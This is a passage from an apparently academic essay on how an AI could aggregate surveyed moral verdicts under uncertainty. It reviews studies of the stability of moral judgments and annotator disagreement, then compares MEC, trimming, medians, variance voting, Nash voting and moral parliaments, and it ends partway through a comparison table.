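In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked again six to eight days later, changing the characters' names to make the dilemmas less recognizable. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). On an average dilemma, 49% changed their rating. About half of these stayed on the same side of the scale, but 14% of all participants crossed to the other side, moving an average of 3.6 points, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. More than half of participants reversed their judgment on at least one of the six dilemmas.

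Some people who reversed their verdicts might have thought of a better argument during the week between rounds. To check, the researchers invited everyone back for a third round and got usable answers from 241 people. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, their new verdicts should mostly have lasted. Instead, the odds of reversing between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for those who had reversed before. About 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one, but these people accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. Most of the reversals therefore look like wavering, or like people not taking hypothetical deaths very seriously, a possibility the researchers also raise.

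In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared verdicts on dilemmas about killing one to save five with responses to two questionnaires about general moral statements. Their stability was similar on three measures, even though the dilemmas are unusual.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare a person who reverses a verdict with two epistemic peers who disagree. You can sometimes dismiss an opponent as less competent than you are, but it is much harder to dismiss your own judgment from last week that way. A reversal is therefore a good reason for an individual to lose confidence, but we learn less from it about how many verdicts in a survey are wrong. If each dilemma has one right answer, every reversal includes at least one mistake, so a 14% reversal rate means that at least 7% of the verdicts were wrong, whereas a 60–40 split means that at least 40% were.

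Two or three rounds are too few to estimate each person's pᵢ. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, came much closer by asking people up to 20 times which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Their larger study had ten sessions of 60 choices each over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in each session, with the patients' sides swapped and their characteristics reordered. The results cover the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

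On the three repeated choices that the researchers expected to be easy, over 99% of answers favored the same patient, and individuals almost never changed their answers. The other three were harder. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second 20, but the second had waited seven years for a kidney instead of five and could work longer hours afterwards. The first patient received 63.2% of the answers. On average, participants chose the patient they personally picked most often 85.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points between participants.

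These figures are enough to calculate the two kinds of variation. Someone who picks their usual favorite a fraction s of the time has a variance of s(1 − s), or s − s². The average of s² is the square of the average plus the square of the standard deviation, so the variation within raters is

0.858 − (0.858² + 0.141²) ≈ 0.102

The total is 0.632 × 0.368 ≈ 0.233, which leaves 0.131 between raters. The table gives the same calculation for all three hard choices.

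| | Share for the more popular option | Total variance | Within raters | Between raters | Expected agreement on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful population | 60% | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 | 52% |
| Divided population | 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 | 100% |
| First kidney choice | 63.2% | 0.233 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 80% |
| Second kidney choice | 52.9% | 0.249 | 0.097 | 0.152 | 81% |
| Third kidney choice | 71.9% | 0.202 | 0.085 | 0.117 | 83% |

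About two fifths of the variance comes from individuals answering inconsistently. The true fraction is probably slightly higher, because estimating a person's variance from 10 to 20 answers understates it by roughly 5 to 10%. A designer would therefore be substantially wrong to treat the 63–37 split as either a contest between two settled camps or shared doubt.

The averages also don't show how much participants differed in consistency. On the first choice, 20 participants chose their usual favorite at or near 100% of the time, while nine chose theirs only about 50 to 60% of the time. Real populations may contain both a divided group and a doubtful group.

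The wavering doesn't seem to come from haste. Participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1, on the second kidney choice). The researchers also estimated from each person's answers how much weight that person gave to each characteristic. On the hard choices, people wavered more when these weights put the two patients closer together (a rank correlation of 0.54 between steadiness and the gap between the patients).

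Boerstler and colleagues point out, though, that some participants may have been indifferent. A close decision therefore doesn't necessarily show doubt. A person who is certain that two patients have equal claims would also alternate between them if the survey didn't allow a tie. If the AI interpreted these answers as moral doubt, it might look for an argument to settle the matter when the person thinks a coin toss would be fair.

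The researchers also trained a statistical model on each participant's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Predictions matched on 79.6% of pairs for two models of the same person from different sessions, and on 73.4% for models of two different people. Some of the inconsistency comes from the modeling, because predictions matched on only 88.6% of pairs even when the models were trained on the answers of an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule. The comparison between people also used models trained on all of each person's sessions, which should make them less noisy than the single-session models. Still, the 6.2-point gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with one another is surprisingly small.

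### Asking people how sure they are

A designer can also ask raters for their credences and apply the variance formula to those. If cᵢ is rater i's credence in the comfort view, the average of cᵢ(1 − cᵢ) measures doubt within raters, and the variance of the cᵢ measures how much raters differ. In the doubtful population, the first is 0.24 and the second is zero. The 100 doubtful raters who unanimously said "lie" get the same figures, so asking for credences shows doubt that could not be seen in their verdicts. In the divided population, the figures are reversed.

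In their experiment with dilemmas from Reddit, Chen and colleagues collected something close to this by asking people to rate their confidence on a four-point scale with both their first and second verdicts. People who started at the highest level of confidence had 46% lower odds of switching sides or losing confidence than people who started at the lowest, after adjusting for the information they saw and for personality.

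The control group, which saw nothing about other people's opinions, was in effect retested within minutes. Its rate of change was 5.3%, even counting losses of confidence that left the verdict unchanged. That is well below the 14% who reversed after a week in the sacrifice study. The dilemmas were different, but memory probably explains much of the gap, because people can easily repeat a recent answer.

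Among participants who saw only how Reddit users had split, 27.3% of those who found themselves in the minority switched sides or lost confidence, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. Nearly three quarters of the minority did neither, which is roughly what we would expect from a population divided into people with settled views. But an unsure participant could also do neither if they saw no reason to care what Reddit users think. One participant who kept the same judgment wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions."

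A four-point rating is also not a credence, because one person may choose the top level at 80% confidence and another only at 99%. People rated their confidence in the verdict as a whole, so a low rating might reflect doubt about what happened in the story rather than doubt about right and wrong.

Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, reports that ordinary people's uncertainty about moral cases has two dimensions that closely track the philosophers' distinction between factual and moral doubt. So raters may well be able to report the two separately. Jabarian (2023), in *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale*, set out to establish moral uncertainty as an empirical fact and developed a survey using focus groups of US citizens and interviews with policymakers. That much preparation suggests that it is hard to word a question about moral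 doubt so that people understand it as intended.

Theisen also found that lay people think about moral doubt differently from the philosophers who write about it. These philosophers tend to assume that there is a moral fact to be uncertain about, and ordinary people don't reliably share that assumption. So when a rater reports being "60% sure" that the lie is right, the designer can't take for granted that this is a credence in an objective moral truth.

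Lay people in Theisen's research also didn't regard moral ignorance as an excuse. Theisen thinks this casts doubt on whether they believe moral uncertainty should affect decisions, which would be a problem for an AI that applies MEC on their behalf. But someone who believes that people in moral doubt should be careful also has good reason to blame a person who never considered whether they were doing wrong. To find out whether raters accept the reasoning behind MEC, a researcher would have to ask them what a doubtful person should do, as well as how much to blame an ignorant one.

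### Irreducible disagreement

Researchers who collect labels for training AI face the same problem whenever annotators disagree. They often distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the next roll of a die, would remain however much data one collected. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so learning more can reduce it. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025), a method for training on conflicting labels, treats disagreement between annotators as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, and an annotator's low confidence or poor reliability as uncertainty in the measurement.

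Calling disagreement irreducible makes sense if the goal is to predict the next label. Suppose an AI must predict what a randomly chosen rater will say about the lie. In both the doubtful and the divided population, its best prediction is a 0.6 probability of "lie", and surveying more people won't improve it. If the AI also knows who the rater is and how that person answered before, it can predict the answer with certainty in the divided population, but its best prediction in the doubtful one is still 0.6. So whether the disagreement is irreducible depends on what the AI knows about the people who disagree.

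Neither prediction is about whether the lie is right. If there is a moral truth, doubt about it is a lack of knowledge, which an argument could in principle reduce. An AI that follows the proposal represents this doubt with a number that annotation researchers consider irreducible. Calling the disagreement epistemic wouldn't solve this, because in annotation research that term usually refers to what a model has yet to learn about the labels. A model could learn all of that and still have learned only what people say about ethics.

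The label can also be premature. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied disagreement over which values a text expresses, such as care, fairness or loyalty. Features of the wording, including its complexity, emotional tone and irony, explained about 18% of the variation in disagreement for tweets, 10% for Reddit posts and 3% for arguments. Clearer writing might remove some of that disagreement. Most of the variation remained unexplained, but the annotators' own politics or morals, which the datasets didn't record, might have explained more of it.

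*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) shows how closely the term "aleatoric uncertainty" has become tied to disagreement. It tests a model's estimates of aleatoric uncertainty by how well they match annotators' disagreement across 23 categories of emotion. The correlations were 0.49 and 0.56 for two ways of training the model, and fell to 0.34 and 0.42 on fresh data. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the model could predict which emotions people disagree about, not whether individual annotators were unsure or confidently held different views.

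*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) describes human disagreement as inherent, but analyzes it with a model in which every text has one true label and annotators differ in how often they get it wrong. The model was applied to more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people, who marked which moral values a text expressed. By its estimate, people missed about 53% of the moral content on average. Assuming one true label may be fair for a reading task, where an annotator can overlook something that is plainly in the text. If we applied the model to the lie, we would be assuming that either the 60 or the 40 were mistaken, and inferring which group it was partly from how often each rater agreed with the others.

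It is safer to leave the interpretation open until the data can settle it. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not classify variation in advance as signal or noise, and notes that it occurs within annotators as well as between them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, go further and separate the influences on a label into how people generally understand the item, how the particular annotator consistently understands it, how ambiguous it is, how strict or careless the annotator tends to be, and passing influences such as tiredness.

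Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 language-inference questions. Four annotators had labeled each question and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When the researchers counted departures from the consensus as errors, differences between questions accounted for the most variation (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale), followed by differences between annotators (0.30) and between rounds (0.22). Most of the attributable variation therefore came from some questions being harder than others for everyone.

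They also propose looking at who accepts whose explanations. If everyone rejects one another's answers to certain questions, those questions are probably confusing. If certain pairs of annotators regularly accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's, the annotators probably fall into different camps. This test would be useful for moral verdicts, since raters in the divided population should split into two groups. It would identify moral doubt less clearly, because a case can confuse everyone for other reasons. In one of the researchers' examples, an annotator may label the remark "Oh, that's just perfect" offensive one day and harmless the next, depending on whether it seems sarcastic.

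### What a moral dataset should record

The most obvious addition is to ask each person for a verdict on the same cases more than once. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should routinely measure whether annotators agree with themselves over time, and its systematic review found that few do. At least three rounds are necessary, because two can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from wavering. The rounds should be far enough apart for people to forget their answers, and each should present the cases in a new order with different names in them.

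For a fixed number of verdicts, asking the same raters repeatedly makes the estimated share less precise. Suppose the designer can collect 300 verdicts and raters vary as much as they did on the first kidney choice. Asking 300 people once gives a standard error for the share of √(0.233/300), or 2.8 percentage points. Asking 100 people three times gives √(0.131/100 + 0.102/300), or 4.1 points. A sensible compromise is to ask most raters once and bring back a random subset. Some of that subset will drop out, and those who stay may be more consistent in their verdicts than those who leave. In the larger kidney study, only 29 of the 82 people who joined answered everything.

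Raters should also give a credence from 0 to 100% with each verdict, and ideally two. For the lie to the daughter, they could estimate how likely she is to find out, and how likely it is that lying is right if she never does. They should also be able to answer that the two options are equally good, so that the designer doesn't mistake indifference for doubt.

Finally, raters should give their reasons and reassess those reasons later, as the annotators did in the language-inference study. If someone says "lie" in March and "tell the truth" in May, their reasons may show that they imagined a different daughter the second time. If they reject their earlier reasoning about the same facts, it is more likely that their moral view changed.

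Even then, the designer could not check the credences against the truth, as one can check a weather forecaster's, so a rater who says 90% may be no more confident than another who says 70%. Some raters may also give a higher number because they find the lie more upsetting, not because they are more certain it is wrong.

If the designer measured the raters' credences perfectly and used their average instead of the share, the unanimous doubters would no longer make the AI certain. But the average is 0.6 for the unanimous doubters, the doubtful population and the divided one, so MEC would give the lie a score of −1.4 in all three cases. The designer would have to change the decision rule as well as the survey to make the AI respond differently to doubt and disagreement.

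## Can a few raters with extreme views control the decision?

Suppose 99 of the 100 raters think the lie to the grieving daughter is better than the truth by 1 unit, and one rater thinks it is worse by 1,000. An AI that follows the proposal has credences of 0.99 and 0.01, so

EC(lie) = 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.99 − 10 = −9.01

and it tells the truth. Any stakes above 99 units would have had the same effect. In general, one rater among n overrules the rest if that rater's stakes are more than n − 1 times theirs. Surveying more people therefore makes control by one rater harder but never rules it out.

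A person in moral doubt can limit the influence of a bizarre view by giving it a credence of one in a billion. The proposal doesn't allow this, because any view that one of 100 raters holds gets a credence of at least 0.01. If a rater types 1,000 but meant to type 10, the mistaken answer gets the same credence.

Treating the verdicts as evidence doesn't reliably help either. If the raters are independent and each is right 55% of the time, a 99–1 split gives the lone rater's view a credence of about 1 in 350 million, so 1,000 units are far too few to matter. But if the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the rough correction for shared influences gives that view a credence of about 0.14, and any stakes above about 6 units would let it control the decision.

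### How little credence is enough?

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with another version of the FROBO example. FROBO, the firefighting robot, is in a burning residential building, and human firefighters are about five minutes away. A person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50% chance they are still inside. FROBO has time for only one room.

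Utilitarianism favors the left room, where FROBO can expect to save two people, and scores it −1 against −2 for the right. Deontology includes a near-absolute duty to save someone who is in immediate danger, and scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. Nearly all of FROBO's stakeholders are utilitarians, so its credences are 0.99 and 0.01:

EC(left) = 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99

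EC(right) = 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

FROBO goes right. The rooms differ by 1 unit under utilitarianism and by 9,000 under deontology, so deontology determines the choice at any credence above 1 in 9,001. Szabo and Modgil, who would adjust FROBO's credences to its circumstances, leave open whether this would reduce fanaticism or make it worse. The adjustment would have to be drastic to help here. Cutting deontology's credence to a tenth for both rooms would still leave it at about nine times that threshold.

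A view with low credence can sometimes reasonably decide a case. For example, if two views with equal credence and equal stakes disagree, a third view with a credence of 0.01 can break the tie. Szabo and colleagues therefore define fanaticism as a systematic weakness of a decision rule. In their terms, a group of views dominates if the rule ranks the options the same way when applied to that group alone as when applied to all the views, but differently when applied to the remaining views alone. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever views and options one starts with, one can add new views that dominate and have a total credence of at most k. If this holds for every k, however small, the rule is Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

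They prove that MEC is Pascalian. For example, suppose there are two options and the existing views favor one by an average of D units. A new view with credence k can reverse the result by opposing that option by more than D(1 − k)/k units. When D is 1 and k is 0.01, this threshold is the 99 units from the lie example. Since k is never zero, some finite number is always large enough.

Maximin, which picks the option whose worst score across all views is highest, is also Pascalian. It ignores credences, so one sufficiently pessimistic view can control the decision.

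Two other rules are less prone to fanaticism. The k-trimmed mean works like MEC, but for each option it first discards the lowest-scoring views, up to a total credence of k, and the highest-scoring views, up to the same total. Szabo and colleagues prove that it isn't fanatical for views with a total credence of k or less, but is for any larger amount. If FROBO trims 10% from each end, it discards deontology, compares −1 with −2 and goes left. The weighted median trims as much as possible and scores each option by the view in the middle. It isn't fanatical for views with a total credence below one half.

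### When the stakes belong to people

Philosophers who discuss fanaticism usually imagine one person working out how much is at stake according to a moral theory. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that computing a theory's preferences is in principle more straightforward than getting people to reveal theirs. A designer who surveys raters has to ask them how much they think is at stake or infer it from their choices. Martinho and colleagues' model of commuters showed that inferred stakes can easily reflect how consistent a group's choices are rather than how much the group thinks is at stake.

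If the designer asks raters how much worse one option is than another, they have a reason to exaggerate, because those who do gain influence over those who answer honestly. Suppose the lone honesty rater thinks the lie is worse by only 5 units. Reporting 5 gives the lie a score of 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94, and the AI lies. Reporting 100 gives it 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the AI tells the truth. The rater doesn't need to know much about the other 99 to see that a bigger number is safer. Once the others notice, they can report 2 units each, and the lone rater then has to report more than 198 to prevent the lie.

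A designer could stop this escalation with a fixed scale, say from −10 to 10. Raters who exaggerate would then all choose one end or the other, and on a yes-or-no question the weighted sum would amount to a majority vote. The AI would lose the information about stakes that was supposed to make MEC better than majority voting.

MacAskill and colleagues dismiss the problem of misreporting in their discussion of voting rules for moral uncertainty. They argue that "theories aren't agents", so a person who misstates what a theory implies deceives only herself. This is a good reply for one person deliberating alone, but it doesn't help a designer, because raters are agents and some will care about the result.

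### Prohibitions without a number

Many of the raters who would cause the AI the most trouble aren't exaggerating. They may have no number that honestly expresses their view, like the Kantian who wouldn't accept "5 units worse" as a description of an absolute ban on lying.

The obvious alternative is to assign a forbidden act a value of minus infinity. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 units, and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. If lying has a value of minus infinity under the ban, Doug must not lie as long as his credence in the ban is above zero.

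One such view won't necessarily decide the outcome. Among many raters, one may think it absolutely wrong to lie to the daughter and another may think it absolutely wrong to add to her grief. Both options then score minus infinity, and MEC can't rank them. MacAskill and colleagues reject a suggestion they take from Jacob Ross, that a rational person should give such views zero or infinitesimal credence. They think it would be overconfident to dismiss a view that Kant and Anscombe held, at least on some interpretations. A designer who follows the proposal can't choose to give these views so little credence anyway, because the raters set the credence.

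Their main reply is that infinite stakes also cause trouble when people are uncertain about facts, such as whether an infinitely good heaven exists, and that whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it here. They also suggest treating the ban as a ranking with no quantities and applying the Borda count to it.

They also suggest questioning how the views are put on a common scale. It seems natural to assume that utilitarians and absolutists agree about the value of saving a life, which makes lying infinitely bad by comparison for the absolutist. One could instead assume that they agree about how bad a lie is. Saving a life would then be almost worthless to the absolutist, and the ten lives would easily outweigh the lie for the utilitarian. Doug can split his credence between two versions of utilitarianism, one scaled each way. With their numbers, he should lie if his credence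 in the version scaled by lying is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism, or about 0.01%.

This works for Doug because he can introspect about how plausible each scaling is. No survey would supply these credences, because a utilitarian rater has a view about lies and lives but not about how to put that view on the same scale as an absolutist's. So the designer would have to invent the credence that decides the case.

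### Trimming and medians

Trimming prevents the lone rater from controlling the decision. If the AI discards 10% of the raters from each end, it drops the −1,000 rating, every remaining rater prefers the lie, and the AI lies. Trimming also preserves the result in the original example, where 60 raters favor the lie by 1 unit and 40 oppose it by 5. Discarding individual raters leaves 50 in favor and 30 opposed, for an average of (50 − 150)/80 = −1.25, so the AI still tells the truth.

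The example of slavery shows the drawback of trimming. Suppose 90 raters consider keeping slavery 1 unit better than abolishing it, and ten abolitionists consider it 50 units worse. MEC favors abolition. An AI that trims 10% from each end discards every abolitionist and keeps slavery. With 5% trimming, five abolitionists remain and the average is (85 − 250)/90, or about −1.8, which favors abolition. Choosing k therefore means deciding how many people must object to an atrocity before their objection counts at all, and the mathematics doesn't determine that number.

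Trimming also makes the result depend on how the designer groups the raters. Suppose there are 11 abolitionists and k is 10%. If they are grouped as a single view with a credence of 0.11, that view is too large to discard, and slavery scores 0.89 − 5.5 = −4.61. If they are treated as 11 individuals, trimming removes ten raters from each side, leaving one abolitionist against 79 others, and slavery scores (79 − 50)/80, or about 0.36. MEC gives −4.61 under both groupings.

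With a median, a view held by more than half the raters determines the decision, however much the others believe is at stake. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem a serious drawback, and they lean towards trimming with a moderate k.

Both rules also require more of the scores than MEC does. Suppose there are three equally common views. Two score the lie 1 and the truth 0, and the third scores the lie 0 and the truth 5. The median score is 1 for the lie and 0 for the truth, so the AI lies. Now suppose we add 10 to both scores on one of the views that favor the lie. This doesn't change which option that view favors or by how much, but the medians become 1 for the lie and 5 for the truth, so the AI tells the truth. Such shifts don't affect MEC's choice. To use a median, the designer must know that a zero means the same thing on every view, which is hard to establish with a survey.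 Taking the median of each rater's difference between the two options would avoid this problem, but with two options it is equivalent to majority voting.

### Giving every view an equal say

Another approach rescales the views so that large numbers don't give any of them extra influence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every view and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favors views that sort all acts into two categories. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people forced to live in agony. If Lockhart's rule covers all possible acts, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as that outcome is on the utilitarian one. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism is only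 0.000001%, so the rule still leads to fanaticism.

They recommend variance voting instead, which gives every view's scores the same variance. A view that scores every option the same has no influence on a decision, so one can measure a view's influence by how far its scores are from being all equal. With finitely many options, that distance corresponds to the standard deviation of the scores. They reach the same rule by requiring that views have equal voting power. When one knows nothing about how credence will be divided among the views, a tiny increase in credence in any view should improve the expected result by the same amount, as measured by that view's standards.

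They mean the rule only for views whose stakes can't be compared. When one view really does have more at stake, equalizing would discard that information. They also accept that one can't be unfair to a theory. Because raters are people and can be treated unfairly, an equal say has a more natural justification for them than for the theories it was designed for.

Like Takeshita and colleagues, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to calculate the variance over only the options at hand. As the lie example showed, with just two options this amounts to counting the raters on each side, so the lone honesty rater and the ten abolitionists both lose.

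### Teaching an agent to vote

Ecoffet and Lehman implemented two ways of giving moral theories an equal say in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each theory has its own reward, equal to the choiceworthiness it assigns to the agent's action, and the theories share control of one agent.

In Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program with a fixed voting budget for the whole episode. At every step, each program votes for or against each available action, with votes of any size its remaining budget allows. Voting uses up some of its budget. The agent weights the votes by the theories' credences and takes the action with the highest total. All the programs learn at once, each to maximize its own reward. Ideally, they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no program could do better by changing only its own votes.

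Variance voting doesn't let the programs choose their votes. For each theory i, the agent learns Qᵢ(a), the total choiceworthiness it can expect on that theory after taking action a, given how the agent will really behave afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest value of

C₁ × (Q₁(a) − μ₁)/σ₁ + C₂ × (Q₂(a) − μ₂)/σ₂ + …

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, μᵢ is the average of Qᵢ over the actions available at that moment, and σᵢ is the square root of the theory's average variance over all the situations the agent meets. Because of that averaging, a theory can still have more influence in situations where more is at stake on it. Ecoffet and Lehman show that this rule follows from Nash voting, under simplifying assumptions, if votes cost their square and each theory has to vote in line with its real preferences.

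They tested both methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley is heading for X people, with X between 1 and 10. The agent can divert it by standing on a switch, but this harms one bystander. Utilitarianism counts every harm, so it scores switching −1 and doing nothing −X. Deontology counts only harms the agent causes, so it scores switching −1 and doing nothing 0.

As X grows, a sensible agent should need less credence in utilitarianism to pull the switch. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won whether X was 2 or 10. Each program had only one decision to spend its budget on, so it spent everything even when it had little at stake. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row without knowing how many people the next one would threaten, the programs began to save votes for the more serious case, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to stakes. Variance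 voting was sensitive to stakes even with one trolley.

Another version tested whether the agent could compromise:

| | Push a large man onto the track | Divert the trolley into 2 people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Neither theory ranks diverting the trolley first, but when X is large, diverting is nearly as good as pushing by utilitarian standards and far better than pushing by deontological ones. Nash voting essentially never chose diverting, because slightly more credence was always enough for a theory's first choice to win. Variance voting chose it when the credences were fairly close.

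Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added an option to trigger a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. Doomsday scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. The agent never chose it, but its presence made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have pulled the switch. With five people on the track and only the two original options, the agent pulls the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. Adding doomsday raises utilitarianism's standard deviation to about 140, but deontology's to only 4.5. Dividing by these standard deviations shrinks the utilitarian preference for switching from 4 units to 4/140 and the deontological preference for doing nothing from 1 unit to 1/4.5, so the agent now pulls the switch only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.89.

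An option that every theory ranks last can be deleted, but a single theory that ranks doomsday above last would keep it on the list, even if that theory has a tiny credence. An AI that polls people would have the same weakness, and whoever writes the list of options could exploit it. Nash voting was immune to this, but it often failed to stabilize during training, and in one sequence of trolley problems it may have had no stable outcome.

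These are toy experiments, with two theories, hand-written scores and one training run per variant, but they show that an equal say can mean quite different things. Stakes don't affect the result when each theory gets an equal budget for every decision, but they do when one budget has to cover many decisions.

### A budget for each rater

A designer can apply this to people by having each rater judge many cases. Suppose every rater judges 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI divides each rater's stakes by that rater's typical stakes (the square root of the average square). The 99 raters who see 1 unit at stake in every case keep a weight of 1. The lone honesty rater sees 1,000 units at stake in the lie and 1 in every other case, so this rater's typical stakes are about 100, and the lie gets a weight of about 1,000 / 100 = 10. The lie then scores about 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, so the AI tells it.

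If the ten abolitionists likewise see 50 units at stake in slavery and 1 in each other case, their typical stakes are about 5.1 and their weight on slavery is about 9.8. Slavery then scores 0.90 − 0.98 = −0.08, so the AI narrowly favors abolition. A rater's weight on any case can't exceed 10, the square root of the number of cases, however large the numbers they report. Raters gain no influence by reporting equally high stakes in every case, and exaggerating the stakes in one case reduces their influence over the others.

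The squares in the rule matter. Without them, if each rater had 100 points to spread over the 100 cases, one rater who put all 100 on the lie would beat 99 raters who put 1 point each on it.

Raters could still manipulate the rule by exaggerating only where they expect a close result. The designer also has to choose the 100 cases, and padding the list with trivial questions would help raters concentrate their influence. A more basic problem is that the rule compares each rater's stakes only with that rater's other stakes, so someone who rightly sees a great deal at stake in every case gets no more influence than someone who hardly cares about any of them.

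### Putting the views in a parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, introduced the idea of picturing a morally uncertain person as a parliament with delegates for each moral view. The delegates bargain and vote, so those for one view can concede questions they consider minor and win one they consider vital. Bostrom suggests that someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to reducing existential risk.

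In an ordinary vote, a party with 51% of the seats has no reason to bargain. Bostrom's delegates therefore act as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, although, unknown to them, the option with the most votes always wins. Even a small party could win the imagined lottery, so every delegate has a reason to look for an option that others would accept. Newberry and Ord develop this idea.

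In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty delegates care only about human welfare and prefer the pie, 30 count the suffering of vertebrates, 10 count the suffering of all animals, and 20 think eating pork is always wrong. Few delegates rank the curry first, but nobody strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect it to win.

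They argue that the parliament resists fanaticism because a view's number of delegates depends only on its credence, not on how high the stakes are according to that view. In the lie example, the lone honesty delegate can't force the other 99 to choose telling the truth. It might offer its vote on other matters, or propose that the assistant decline to answer and suggest that the daughter talk to her father's doctor.

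MEC is worse at finding such compromises. Suppose one view scores options A, B and C at 10, 0 and 4, and another scores them at 0, 10 and 4. Whatever the credences in the two views, either A or B has an expected score of at least 5, so MEC never picks C, the option that both views find tolerable.

The parliament could lead the AI to make circular choices. If a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Taking decisions one at a time can also produce a sequence of choices that every view considers worse than some alternative. Newberry and Ord note that one vote on everything the agent will ever do would avoid this but be far too complicated to use.

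The deception is a more immediate problem for an AI that serves real people. Newberry and Ord stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know how the parliament really decides, and they admit that real delegates would find out. A designer could hold an honest lottery instead. But Ecoffet and Lehman warn that if a view with 0.1% credence favors a disastrous action, an agent that holds a lottery for every decision will eventually take that action.

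*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an automated version, in which an AI simulates stakeholders with different values who deliberate, negotiate and vote, and then follows the outcome. Simulated delegates can't discover the deception from the results, and raters can't bargain dishonestly because they don't take part in the negotiation. But the AI has to work out what each stakeholder would refuse to give up. If it portrays the honesty delegate as willing to trade, it removes a sincere absolute prohibition before the vote.

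### Desires instead of choiceworthiness

Makins thinks the trouble starts with the question that MEC asks. Instead of asking how much value a moral theory assigns to an option, he would ask how much the person deciding would want that option, supposing the theory were true. The rest of the calculation stays the same:

ED(A) = P(T₁) × d(A | T₁) + … + P(Tₙ) × d(A | Tₙ)

where d(A | T₁) is how much the person would desire A on the supposition that T₁ is true.

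This assigns a number to a prohibition without assuming that the prohibition itself contains one. In Makins's example, someone is deciding whether to tell a friend the painful truth about his singing, and gives some credence to a commandment against lying. The person can imagine that the commandment is binding and ask how much they would then want to tell the truth, given everything else they care about.

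It also weakens fanaticism, because people's motivation needn't be proportional to the stakes under a theory. If a white lie is worse than a war under some theory, a person can suppose that the theory is true and still want to avoid the lie only somewhat. Makins accepts that someone with extreme desires would still get extreme recommendations, but doubts that this is a problem, since the decision would reflect what that person wants. He also accepts that his solution fails on the strong view that judging an act right always gives a person overriding motivation to do it.

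An AI that decides for others needs someone's desires to put in the formula. If it uses its own, the designer has in effect chosen them. If the AI were built to prefer the truth by only 20 units on the supposition that lying is absolutely wrong, the lie would get 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, but the designer's choice of 20 would have determined the result. If the AI uses the raters' desires, the lone rater can report a desire of 1,000 units and control the decision again. Makins's defense of extreme desires doesn't help here, because the other 99 raters don't share them. Comparing desires between people is also harder than comparing one person's desires under different suppositions, which is all his account requires.

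### Can an AI be sensitive to stakes without fanaticism?

One could reply that the lone rater isn't a problem. Makins points out that people wear seatbelts even though they probably won't crash, because a crash would be so much worse than the inconvenience. Hedging between moral views makes sense for the same reason. If an AI should ignore an unlikely view whenever its stakes are high enough to matter, it might as well follow the majority without considering stakes. On Makins's account, swamping, where an unlikely view controls the decision because its stakes are so high, comes with being sensitive to stakes.

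The reply is right that no sharp line separates prudence from fanaticism, but that doesn't mean an AI must accept stakes of any size. The table shows how the rules treat the lone honesty rater and the ten abolitionists, using the same numbers as before.

| Rule | 99 favor the lie by 1, one opposes it by 1,000 | 90 favor slavery by 1, ten oppose it by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | Truth | Abolition |
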